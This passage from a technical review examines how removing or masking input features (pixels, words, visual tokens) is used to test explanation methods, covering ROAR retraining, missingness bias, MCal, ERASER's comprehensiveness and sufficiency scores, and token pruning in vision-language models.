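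The random control shows how much a network's accuracy can fall because its input is unfamiliar. ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on clean ImageNet photographs. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the original network scored 0.5%, but a network trained on such images scored 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still present.

If a retrained network can use some evidence, it doesn't follow that the original network could have used it. The retrained network may have learned to rely on different evidence, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings came from a different network. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of which features are important in the dataset.

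Hooker and colleagues' demonstration with artificial data illustrates the difference. They generated 16 columns, four of which contained a signal about the label, and removed the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until they began removing the four signal columns. They conclude that the test without retraining was misleading. However, their formula adds one shared source of noise to all 16 columns, so a model can recover the signal by subtracting a column that holds only noise from one that holds signal plus the same noise. The best-fitting linear model therefore does use the 12 columns and loses useful information when they are removed. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four signal columns alone. The test without retraining correctly showed that the original model relied on the 12 columns, while ROAR correctly showed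 that a model can predict the label just as well without them.

Retraining also introduces new cues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels. If a ranking picks out a bird precisely, the removed pixels form its silhouette, which the network can learn to recognise.

The shape of the removed area affects the score in another way. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared removing scattered random pixels with removing a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither removal uses information about the network. They retrained on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs.

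| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can compensate for scattered missing pixels but not for a missing rectangle. ROAR would therefore score a ranking that puts a rectangle of pixels first much higher than one that puts scattered pixels first, even if both were chosen at random.

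Song and colleagues then blurred the importance maps of real methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it lowered accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently. Some of these improvements were small. Smoothness may also partly explain why two methods did best in Hooker and colleagues' test, since both combine many noisy maps and probably produce smoother ones.

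Training one network on randomly damaged images is an alternative to ROAR that takes less compute. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random. Its predictions then changed much less often under masking, and its own LIME explanation did better than a random one. Retraining made little difference to ViT-S with dropped tokens. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that training with grey patches helped ResNet-50 cope with grey masks, but the network still used the outline of the mask for some classes.

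### Removing words

Language models accept inputs of different lengths, so a word can be removed without a replacement, but their outputs can be unreliable when words are missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example with BERT, an early transformer for text. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each answer by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's score for the mask token. Because that token never appeared in the training examples, its score depends largely on the random starting values and other training settings.

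Hooker and colleagues argued for retraining partly because a fall in accuracy may come from lost information or from an unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that the cause is clear for a given trained model, whose prediction changed because the tester replaced part of the input. They see the problem in how people interpret the result. People expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from data, but the model's response to an unfamiliar input partly reflects accidents of training.

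They compared five ways of removing words:

- replacing them with the mask token
- keeping them in place but hiding them from the attention computation
- deleting them
- replacing the numbers that represent them with zeros
- averaging the prediction over plausible replacements

Hase and colleagues trained BERT and its variant RoBERTa ten times each on two classification tasks. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and used accuracy to judge how familiar the altered text was to the model. The mask token and the attention method did best. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention method, zeros were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token, and averaging was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

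All five methods removed the same words, so Hase and colleagues attribute the gaps to unfamiliarity. But the methods differ slightly in the information they remove. A row of mask tokens shows where the missing words were and how many, while deletion hides both. The ranking may also not hold for current language models, many of which have no mask token. The experiment with 30,000 masked tokens showed that even hiding words from attention can do harm in long texts.

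To fix this, they added a damaged copy of every example during training, keeping only 5% to 50% of its tokens and leaving the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on clean text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on damaged text by as much as 22.9 points. The gaps between replacement methods almost disappeared. Unlike ROAR, this approach lets the tester examine the same network that the developer will use, provided the developer agrees to train it this way.

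Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence a model loses when the most important words are removed. After this training, it fell on all the datasets that Hase and colleagues compared, by up to 24 points when they chose the words by random search. They take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores. The scores may also have fallen because the training taught the model to give the original answer with very little evidence. Some examples kept their label after losing 95% of their words, and a model can only answer those correctly by guessing from the words that remain.

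### Filling the gap with plausible content

A generative model can fill a gap with something natural, which avoids black squares and mask tokens. To reduce the influence of any single guess, the tester can average the output over many fillings, weighted by how likely each one is:

Σ p(filling | rest of input) × f(input with that filling)

Suppose a classifier gives "The film was great fun" a 0.90 probability of being positive. In the position of "great", a language model assigns probability 0.5 to "great", 0.3 to "good" and 0.2 to "no", and the classifier's scores for the three versions are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10. The weighted average is 0.45 + 0.255 + 0.02 = 0.725, so the sensitivity is 0.90 − 0.725 = 0.175.

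This number depends on the language model as well as on the classifier. If the language model were certain that the missing word was "great", the average would be 0.90 and the sensitivity zero, even if the classifier used no other word. The method measures what the word adds to its context. Balasubramanian and Feizi describe the same problem with images. If a tester removes a dog's snout, an image generator may draw another one.

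The replacement can also add evidence for a different answer, as "no" does here. That may be why averaging did so badly in Hase and colleagues' comparison. For tables, the equivalent is to sample a missing value from rows similar to the one being tested.

### Correcting the output instead

Sridhar and colleagues leave the input and the network alone and correct the network's output. Their method, MCal, works on the logits, which are the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. If z is the list of logits for a damaged input, the corrected list is

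R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to learn. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet there are about a million, and Sridhar and colleagues recommend a simpler W when there are many classes.

They choose W and b to minimise the average of

−log( corrected probability of the class predicted on the clean input )

over many pairs of clean and damaged inputs. This loss is convex, meaning that it has no false minimum in which the search could get stuck, because the corrected logits depend linearly on W and b. The guarantee applies to the loss and not to the KL divergence that defines the bias, which is a different quantity.

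Suppose a model always predicts 80% "healthy" and 20% "tumour" for a completely masked scan, although its predictions on clean scans split evenly. The correction adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the "tumour" logit. This restores a 50/50 split, which is a sensible prediction for an input with no information.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. They used a vision transformer for three sets of images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two sets of exam questions, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for three tables. They replaced image patches with black, words with a placeholder and table values with the mean. MCal often left less bias than retraining did, although retraining was best on the brain scans. Fitting MCal's correction took a few seconds. XGBoost can accept missing values directly, but leaving values missing increased the bias on two of the tables.

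They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artifact of the output rather than a deep flaw in what the network has learned, but their results support a narrower claim. They measured only class frequencies, which a correction can repair without making individual answers right. If a network gives the same logits to two masked scans, one of a healthy brain and one with a visible tumour, no correction of the form Wz + b can tell them apart.

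The comparison with retraining also favoured MCal, because Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each amount of damage but retrained the network only on inputs with about half of their features missing. They report that a single correction for all amounts usually did worse than retraining. In longer training runs on the tables, either method could do better.

A larger concern is that MCal is always trained to match the clean prediction, even where the damage has removed the evidence for it. If the mask covers an entire tumour, the loss still rewards the answer "tumour". This does no harm if the logits contain no trace of the tumour, because the correction can then only return the overall frequency of that class, which is 50% in the balanced case above.

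But if 90% of the clean predictions in the fitting data were "tumour", the same correction would return 0.90 for a scan with its tumour hidden. With a clean score of 0.95, the measured sensitivity would be 0.05, and the tumour would appear almost irrelevant. The correction could also amplify a faint cue, such as a slight difference between scanners, that barely influenced the original network. The corrected network would then give the same answer with the tumour hidden, although the original network would have changed its answer.

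Sridhar and colleagues count lower sensitivity after correction as a gain in robustness. Hase and colleagues use the same formula, which they call comprehensiveness, and treat a higher value as a sign of a better explanation. The tester needs to know whether the removed part contained evidence before relying on either interpretation. A useful test would be to fit the correction only with masks that miss the tumour, where the clean prediction is the right target, and then apply it to masks of the same size that cover the tumour. If the network depends on the tumour, its corrected score should still fall.

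### Choosing a replacement and checking the choice

The purpose of the test settles much of the choice:

1. To find out how a system copes with a known fault, use whatever the fault produces. If a broken camera returns black pixels, black is the correct replacement, and any bias it causes belongs in the result.
2. To find out what a transformer relies on, drop the tokens of an image. In text, use the mask token or the attention method with models that support it, and delete words where the shortened text still reads naturally.
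3. To find out what a convolutional network relies on, use layer masking. If that is impractical, compare the mean colour with blur.
4. If the network is still in training, include damaged inputs and test the finished network.
5. To find out whether a dataset contains enough information without a certain feature, retrain without it.
6. If only the logits are available, correct them with a method such as MCal and report the results before and after.

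The tester should repeat the test with several replacements that have different weaknesses. Black and grey squares are too alike to count as independent checks, since both leave flat shapes with sharp edges. The random control should use the same replacement and the same shape as the main test, because scattered patches and solid blocks do very different amounts of damage.

Suppose a tester covers the dog's face in a set of photographs, then covers a block of the same size elsewhere in each picture, and records the average fall in the probability the network assigns to the correct breed.

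| Replacement | Face covered | Other block covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Blur | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Generated content | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

All three differences are positive, which supports the claim that the face matters more than other areas of the same size. The face's exact importance is less certain, so the tester should report the range from 0.15 to 0.25 instead of choosing one value. Black gives the largest fall for the face but the smallest difference from the control, so the fall alone would be misleading.

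Conclusions about individual images are less stable. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) examined whether a vision transformer relied more on the main object or on its surroundings in each of 4,375 photographs. They tested this both by dropping one token at a time and by adding noise to whole regions. The two methods agreed on 59.5% to 79.5% of the images, depending on the model and the scoring rule. The methods also differed in how they marked out the object and how much they removed, so the replacement was not the only cause of disagreement. If the result for an image changes with the method, the tester should report it as unresolved.

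## Removing words to see which ones a prediction needs

The simplest test is leave-one-out, which removes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the original answer falls. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, including one on the full text.

Li and colleagues (2016) gave an early general account of the method in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased words, phrases and even single numbers within the network's representation of a word. They also looked for erasures that improved the model's decisions, because these point to input the model wrongly focuses on. Their score, which *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) restates, is the relative change in −log p, averaged over a dataset, where p is the probability of the correct label. Squaring a probability doubles −log p, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 counts about as much as a fall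 from 0.60 to 0.36, even though the second fall is 24 times as large.

Leave-one-out misses redundant words, such as "great" and "superb" in the earlier example, so ranked deletion removes several words together. An importance method ranks the words, and the tester removes the top few. The method might use the network's attention weights, LIME scores, or gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. The tester then judges the ranking by how far the network's confidence in its original prediction falls. Researchers call a ranking faithful if it reflects what the network used, and plausible if it looks right to people.

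### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two standard scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. DeYoung and colleagues call a selected set of words a rationale. If m(x) is the probability of the original answer on text x, and r is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

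sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.35 without the two top-ranked words and to 0.80 with only those two. Comprehensiveness, the drop from removing the top-ranked words, is 0.55, and sufficiency, the drop from keeping only those words, is 0.10. Both scores look good, but if removing two random words lowers the probability to 0.60, a drop of 0.30, the ranking accounts for only the other 0.25 of the comprehensiveness score.

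The two scores are more useful together, like the delete-one and keep-one checks that distinguished the OR program from the AND program. Low scores for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency suggest that the text contains the same evidence elsewhere.

Both scores depend on how many words the tester removes. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. They call this the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For comprehensiveness it is

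AOPC = 1/(B + 1) × Σ [ m(x) − m(x without the top tokens at level k) ]

where the sum runs from k = 0, which removes nothing, to B = 5. If the five drops are 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.65, they add up to 1.80, and the AOPC is 1.80/6, or 0.30. The name refers to an area, but the formula is a plain average, which gives small removals most of the weight. The two scores take 11 runs per text, plus the cost of the ranking. Leave-one-out would take 4,762 on an average article in ERASER's clinical trials dataset.

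The same percentage also removes different numbers of tokens in different datasets. In those clinical trial articles, 1% is about 48 tokens. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens, even 5% is less than one token, so the first two levels can each remove at most one token, and it would be the same token.

DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings and averaged the scores over ten runs. Their AOPC results for film reviews and a fact-checking dataset show why scoring random rankings matters.

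| Ranking | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | Fact-checking: comprehensiveness | Fact-checking: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On fact-checking, attention did no better than chance. On the reviews, attention agreed best with the evidence people had marked but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, so a plausible ranking need not be the most faithful. LIME did best on both datasets, but it has an advantage in this test because it also scores words by hiding them.

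### Input reduction

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues used a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word scored as least important for as long as the model's answer stays the same. Accurate importance scores should leave the words that justify the answer, but the procedure could leave nonsensical text that the model still answered confidently. People were less accurate when they saw the reduced texts instead of the originals. The results were similar for sentiment analysis, quiz questions and tasks with two inputs.

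Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence and to oversensitivity to small changes in the input. The result also shows that a good sufficiency score doesn't guarantee that a rationale contains evidence a person would accept. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.92 on a meaningless remnant, the remnant's sufficiency is −0.02, which is better than the full text's own score of 0.

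It is less clear what the remnants reveal about how the model handles whole sentences. A classifier trained on full sentences has little basis for judging a single word, and most classifiers have no way to answer "not enough information". If a model labels nearly empty text as positive, a positive review can shrink to almost any word without changing the answer. The search also tends to produce odd remnants, because a ten-word sentence has 1,023 possible non-empty remnants and the procedure needs to find only one that keeps the answer.

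Answering confidently when only a few words of the input are left is a fault in a system whose users type fragments. But it is weak evidence that the model ignored the other words when they were present. A useful control would be to delete words in random order under the same stopping rule. If the remaining text were just as short and odd, the importance scores would not be the cause of those results.

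As a remedy, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models to maximise entropy on the reduced examples, which means spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. This should raise comprehensiveness, because a model that is unsure about fragments loses more confidence when a tester removes words. Hase and colleagues did almost the reverse. They trained models to give the original label on damaged text, which lowered comprehensiveness. The score therefore partly reflects how the developer trained the model to treat fragments.

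### Why masking scores cannot rank models

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) argue in *Robust Infidelity* that it is unsound to apply one importance method to two models and conclude that the model with the higher faithfulness score is more interpretable, as some researchers have done. They masked words one at a time, most important first, until the predicted class changed. Their score, fidelity, is 1 minus the average share of words masked by that point. A text whose predicted class never changes scores zero.

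BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate at classifying Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, but their fidelity scores were very different. Accuracy was measured by macro F1, which gives each class equal weight.

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Comments whose label never changed | 9% | 86% |

About 91% of the comments in this dataset are non-toxic, and removing words from a non-toxic comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's constant answers were therefore mostly appropriate. BERT changed its answer on 91% of the comments, so it must have labelled many non-toxic ones toxic after enough masking. This is probably missingness bias, and it raises the fidelity score.

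The ranking reverses if the calculation leaves out comments whose label never changed. Dividing 11.8 by the 14% of comments whose label changed gives RoBERTa a fidelity of about 84, meaning it changed its answer after losing about 16% of the words. The same calculation gives BERT a fidelity of about 33, meaning it changed its answer after losing about 67% of the words.

Scores measured after masking a fixed number of words have a related problem. Crothers and colleagues illustrate it with a film review excerpt, "The beautiful images and solemn words".

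| Words masked | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, the | 86.0% |
| All except "words" | 94.8% |

The drop is 27 points with three words masked but only 4 with five masked. Deleting the words instead of masking them also left only the word "words", which had a 94.6% probability of being positive. Crothers and colleagues found that masking moved the network's internal representations away from those of ordinary texts, and by different amounts in the two models. They infer that this drift explains the inconsistent scores, which is plausible, but they did not test this directly.

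*Normalized AOPC* (2024) points out that the highest and lowest possible AOPC depend on the model, a problem that would remain even if every masked text looked natural. Suppose a tester removes zero, one and then both words of praise from the review with "great" and "superb". The drops are 0, 0 and 1 for the OR program, which average 1/3, and 0, 1 and 1 for the AND program, which average 2/3. The AND program scores twice as high, although the order of removal makes no difference to either program. The paper adjusts each score for the model's highest and lowest possible AOPC, but this takes a lot of computation and cannot make the model's outputs on unfamiliar text more meaningful.

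Masking a word can also act as an adversarial attack if the word doesn't affect the correct label. In such an attack on text, someone changes a few words so that the classifier makes a mistake although the correct label stays the same. Crothers and colleagues show a world news item about a vote on recalling Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez. Masking "vote" made BERT classify it as business news, and so did an attack that replaced "vote" with "election". The item is still world news, so a better model would not have changed its answer. But if the tester deletes the only word of praise from a review, the correct label may change too, and the model's confidence should fall.

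A high score is therefore desirable on some tasks but may indicate a problem on others. Crothers and colleagues still consider these measures meaningful for comparing importance methods on the same model.

### Training a model to accept masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, address the problem of unfamiliar input by fine-tuning the model on masked text. They leave half of the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the rest, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. When every token is masked, only the length of the text remains, so the model has to learn roughly how common each answer is. Hase and colleagues also trained on damaged copies, but never removed everything.

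Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets without losing accuracy on clean text, although training took up to about twice as long. On fully masked text, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the new models did about as well as that baseline or better. A statistical test on the network's internal activations consistently classified masked texts as familiar inputs only after the new training. Such a test can miss a difference, so the result supports but does not prove the claim that masked texts are familiar to the new models.

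They then tested importance methods as follows:

1. Rank the tokens and mask a fixed share of the most important ones.
2. Rank the remaining tokens again, because masking one word can make another more important.
3. Repeat until every token is masked, recording accuracy at each step.
4. Measure the area between this accuracy curve and the curve for random masking.

Ranking again deals with redundancy. Once the tester has masked "great", the new ranking can put "superb" first.

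On short film reviews, leave-one-out scored 51.6%, integrated gradients 31.8% and the plain size of the gradient 12.2%. One gradient method scored −3.7%, worse than random. Leave-one-out fell to 16.6% when it ignored whether a word supported or opposed the answer, probably because masking opposing words strengthens the original answer. The highest score, 56.4%, came from a search for the masking order that most damages the prediction, so it was directly optimising the test score. Leave-one-out also uses masks, so it shares some of this advantage.

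The method requires the developer's cooperation. Madsen and colleagues developed it for models that already have a mask token and left generative language models, which predict the next token, to later work.

### Erasing part of each word

Comprehensiveness treats all the words in a rationale alike, even if one is far more important than another. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) instead removes part of every word. A network represents a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. If a word has importance 0.8, soft comprehensiveness sets each of its numbers to zero with probability 0.8, and soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability 0.8. The tester doesn't have to choose how many words to remove.

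Soft comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the text is softly erased, divided by the fall when all its embeddings are set to zero. If the probability is 0.90 for the clean text, 0.50 for the softly erased text and 0.40 for the zeroed input, soft comprehensiveness is (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 0.8. It is undefined if zeroing the embeddings leaves the probability unchanged, because the divisor is then zero.

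Zhao and Aletras judged the scores by how often a real importance method did better on them than random importance values. This happened in 52.9% of cases with soft comprehensiveness, compared with 39.4% with the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. Chance would give 50%, so only soft comprehensiveness beat it, and only slightly. Ties count as failures, which may explain some of the low figures. The comparison is also valid only if real methods are more faithful than random values, but attention was no better than random on ERASER's fact-checking data.

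Soft erasure also brings back the problem of unequal damage. Suppose one method gives every word an importance of 0.9 and another gives every word 0.1. Neither ranks the words, but soft comprehensiveness erases 90% of the text for the first and 10% for the second. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found this problem with a Llama model on film reviews, where higher scores reflected how many words the method disturbed. Its corrected metric controls how much of the text remains, and with it, importance methods beat random values only when more than half remained. The paper leaves open whether the model needed more context when less text remained or the methods had ranked the top words wrongly.

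### Estimating word sensitivity across a dataset

Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues (2025), in *SMAB*, estimate which words matter throughout a dataset. An earlier measure counts the separate groups of words that can each change a label, but the number of groups to check grows exponentially with the length of the text. SMAB considers single words and uses a bandit algorithm, which spends most of its trials on options that have produced results while still trying others. Each trial has four steps:

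1. Pick a word, favouring those with high estimated sensitivity.
2. Replace it in the sentences that contain it with words proposed by a masked language model.
3. Check whether the classifier's label flips.
4. Update the word's running average.

Pandey and colleagues estimated how much individual words affect a sentiment classifier, using about 35,000 airline tweets, some of which differed only in a chosen word. The estimated effects were 0.04 for "Newark", 0.09 for "Jeremy", 0.62 for "exceptional" and 0.76 for "creepy". A random username had an estimated effect of 0.93, although changing it should not affect the sentiment. Either the classifier is strangely sensitive to the username or the estimate is wrong, and testing the classifier directly on those tweets would show which.

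The update rule may give common words higher scores, because it records a full score of 1 if any replacement in any sentence flips the prediction. If replacing a word flips the prediction for 1% of sentences, independently, a word found in five sentences has about a 5% chance of scoring 1 in a trial, and a word found in 500 has about a 99% chance. SMAB is therefore better for finding words to investigate than for comparing how strongly they affect the classifier.

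### How recent papers use the scores

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (*DMDINTEL*, 2026) use a deletion test to evaluate a new word-ranking method based on a technique from fluid mechanics. They fine-tuned three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, replaced the words each method ranked highest with spaces, and measured how far accuracy and confidence fell. The fall in confidence is a form of comprehensiveness. Each comparison uses a single model, so differences between models cannot distort the ranking of the methods.

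The design does not include random deletion, so there is no baseline for results such as the 45.5% fall in Llama's accuracy on hateful posts when the words the new method ranks highest are removed. A post may also stop being hateful once its slurs are removed, and the test then counts a correct answer as an error. Joshi and colleagues write that their method consistently ranks first or second, but by their own accuracy figures it ranks last of three methods in four of the nine comparisons.

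*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has better controls. It removes the same number of tokens for every explanation method and adds a random baseline of matching average size. But it counts flipped predictions, a coarser measure than changes in probability.

Its sufficiency score is 1 when the answer survives, so higher is better, whereas lower is better in ERASER. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies the scores to generated biographies and treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as good. Two papers can therefore report opposite numbers for the same behaviour. The biography test includes a random control, and randomly chosen sentences scored badly. Removing the right sentences had a limited effect because a model can write a plausible biography from memory.

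*ICE* (2026) found that faithfulness scores also depend on how the tester removes words. It recommends reporting scores for at least two removal methods, along with random baselines.

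## Pruning tokens to see how much a transformer needs

Token pruning shortens the sequence a transformer processes, so the tester doesn't have to choose a replacement value. Most of the research concerns vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. An image can add hundreds or thousands of tokens to the input, and a model often gives the same answer without most of them.

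LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that many pruning studies still use, divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, which gives 576 visual tokens. A vision encoder, itself a transformer, processes the patches, and a small connecting network then converts its outputs into a form that the language model can process alongside the text.

Each layer of the language model has an attention step, whose weights add up to 1, and a step that processes each token separately, so the model can run on any number of tokens. Suppose a token gives three others the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the tester removes the third of these tokens and nothing else changes, the other two weights become 0.625 and 0.375. Pruning therefore removes content and increases the influence of the remaining tokens.

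### Keeping each token's place

Many language models use rotary position embedding, which makes the attention between two tokens depend on the difference between their position numbers. After pruning, the software can renumber the remaining tokens consecutively or keep their original numbers. In LLaVA's grid, patch 25 is directly below patch 1, and their numbers differ by 24. If pruning removes everything between them, renumbering reduces the difference to 1, as if the two patches were side by side.

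*VPRune* (2026) keeps the original layout with a simple formula:

position = number of tokens before the image + the patch's place in the full image

If 10 text tokens come before the image, patch 25 keeps position 35 no matter how many other patches the tester removes. The text after the image also keeps its original positions. Some newer models give each visual token separate position numbers for time, height and width, as *Where and How to Prune* (2026) describes, so the tester has to preserve all three.

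Whether to renumber the remaining tokens or keep their original position numbers matters most when a model has to locate something. *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on RefCOCO, a test of finding the object that a phrase describes. LLaVA-1.5 scored 55.0 with all its tokens. With 128 tokens, it scored 1.0 after renumbering and 7.1 with the original numbers, so renumbering caused only a small part of the loss. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025) also attributes losses on this kind of task to misaligned positions. *Reroute, Don't Remove* (2026) keeps the original numbers in every pruning method it compares, so that a numbering error does not look like an effect of pruning. Keeping them is a sensible default for a model that has not been retrained. *Efficient Video Sampling* (2025) found that the better choice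 depends on whether developers train the model further after pruning.

### Pruning before the first layer or later

If the tester prunes visual tokens before the language model's first layer, the language model never processes them, but neighbouring tokens may still hold some of their content because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. To remove a region of the picture more completely, the tester has to drop that region's patches before the encoder's first layer, as Jain and colleagues did with their vision transformer.

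Pruning at layer 20 tests only whether the remaining layers still need the tokens. By then, the words of the question have had many layers to gather information from the image, so removing a token may have no effect even if the answer depends heavily on it.

### From saving computation to testing a model

Developers created token pruning mainly to save computation. In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced LLaVA-1.5 from 576 visual tokens to an average of 64 per layer. This cut the arithmetic by about three quarters and the response time from 272 to 162 milliseconds. For that purpose, a good rule for choosing tokens runs quickly and keeps accuracy high.

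A tester who uses pruning as a probe wants to know why accuracy changed or stayed the same. Speed matters less, so the tester can use a slow search for the best tokens, and can remove the highest-ranked tokens as well as the lowest. Some efficient methods merge the removed tokens into the ones they keep, which makes these methods unsuitable as probes because the removed content stays in the network. Averaging the share of tokens kept over all layers is also too vague. Wu and colleagues describe one setting for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model with 28 layers, as keeping 50% of the tokens, but that setting keeps 53% up to layer 25 and 25% after that.

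The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the layer at which to prune, the fraction of tokens to keep and the rule for selecting them.
2. Prune each input, keep the original position numbers, and compare the answer with the one from the full set of tokens.
3. At the same layer, remove the same number of randomly chosen tokens, and repeat this with several random draws.
4. Repeat the comparison across layers and fractions.

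FastV, a well-known pruning rule, discards the visual tokens that receive the least attention at a chosen layer, but papers describe it differently. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) averages the attention from all later tokens, whereas Wu and colleagues describe using only the attention from the last text token. A report should therefore give the formula as well as the name.

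The similarity rule DART picks a few reference tokens and removes the tokens that most resemble them. The diversity rule DivPrune selects tokens one at a time, always adding the one least like any already selected. If three nearly identical patches show grass and one shows a ball, a limit of two tokens would keep the ball and one patch of grass. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025) includes random pruning in its benchmark as a strong baseline for all of these rules.

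### Where random pruning catches up

Wu and colleagues removed 87.5% of the visual tokens at a single layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and varied which layer. On MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, none of the rules they tested for choosing which tokens to remove beat random pruning from about layer 21 onwards. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, the same was true from about layer 24. In LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, randomly pruning 90% of the tokens at layers 16 to 20 worked as well as any rule on all three benchmarks they plotted.

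To explain this, they measured how much each visual token could contribute by itself. At a given layer, they removed all the other visual tokens and recorded the probability of the first token of the correct answer. They then removed the last visual token too. The token's information is

p(correct answer, this visual token only) − p(correct answer, no visual tokens)

This is the keep-one test from the "great" and "superb" example. Wu and colleagues preferred it to deleting one token from the full set because images are so redundant that a single deletion often changes almost nothing. In LLaVA-1.5, selecting tokens by the keep-one score worked at least as well as selecting them by the deletion score.

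In the early layers of LLaVA-1.5, the informative tokens in a baseball photograph clustered around the player, while those on the grass contributed little. The differences shrank from layer 9, and by layer 16 every token's information score was close to zero, so it no longer mattered which ones a pruning rule kept. Wu and colleagues call the layer where this happens the information horizon, and tested it by removing every visual token at once. LLaVA-1.5 did about as well as before on MME when the tokens were removed at layer 16, but on TextVQA it did so only when they were removed at layer 24. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best layer for removing them was about 20 on three general tests and about 27 on two tests of reading text.

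Random pruning can match the pruning rules at layers where the model still needs visual tokens. On TextVQA, it matched the rules in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from layer 24, but the model needed some visual tokens until about layer 27. A tie between those layers therefore doesn't show that the tokens are useless, because the evidence may be spread so evenly among them that any sample contains enough of it.

The measurements by Wu and colleagues don't show that the network has lost the information, though they describe it as vanishing. When all the visual tokens are removed for comparison, the text tokens remain, and these have already been through the earlier layers with the image present. A score of zero could therefore mean that the text tokens have absorbed everything useful. The score can also miss evidence that requires several tokens together, such as a long word that spans four patches, so removing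 all the visual tokens is the more convincing test.

Removing the 75% of tokens with the lowest information at layer 10 raised LLaVA-1.5's MME score by 27.8%. Wu and colleagues infer that uninformative tokens distract the model. But their ranking uses the correct answer, so it gives a higher rank to any token that happens to push the model towards that answer. Some of the gain would therefore appear even if the removed tokens did no harm.

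They also combined an ordinary pruning rule in the early layers with random pruning in the late ones. With an average of 64 tokens per layer, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, from 54.6% with DivPrune alone to 61.3%. Removing all the tokens in the late layers, instead of a random selection, gave 61.6%. The gain therefore probably came from keeping more tokens in the early layers, which late pruning allows for the same average, and not from choosing at random.

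### How much of the loss comes from the rule

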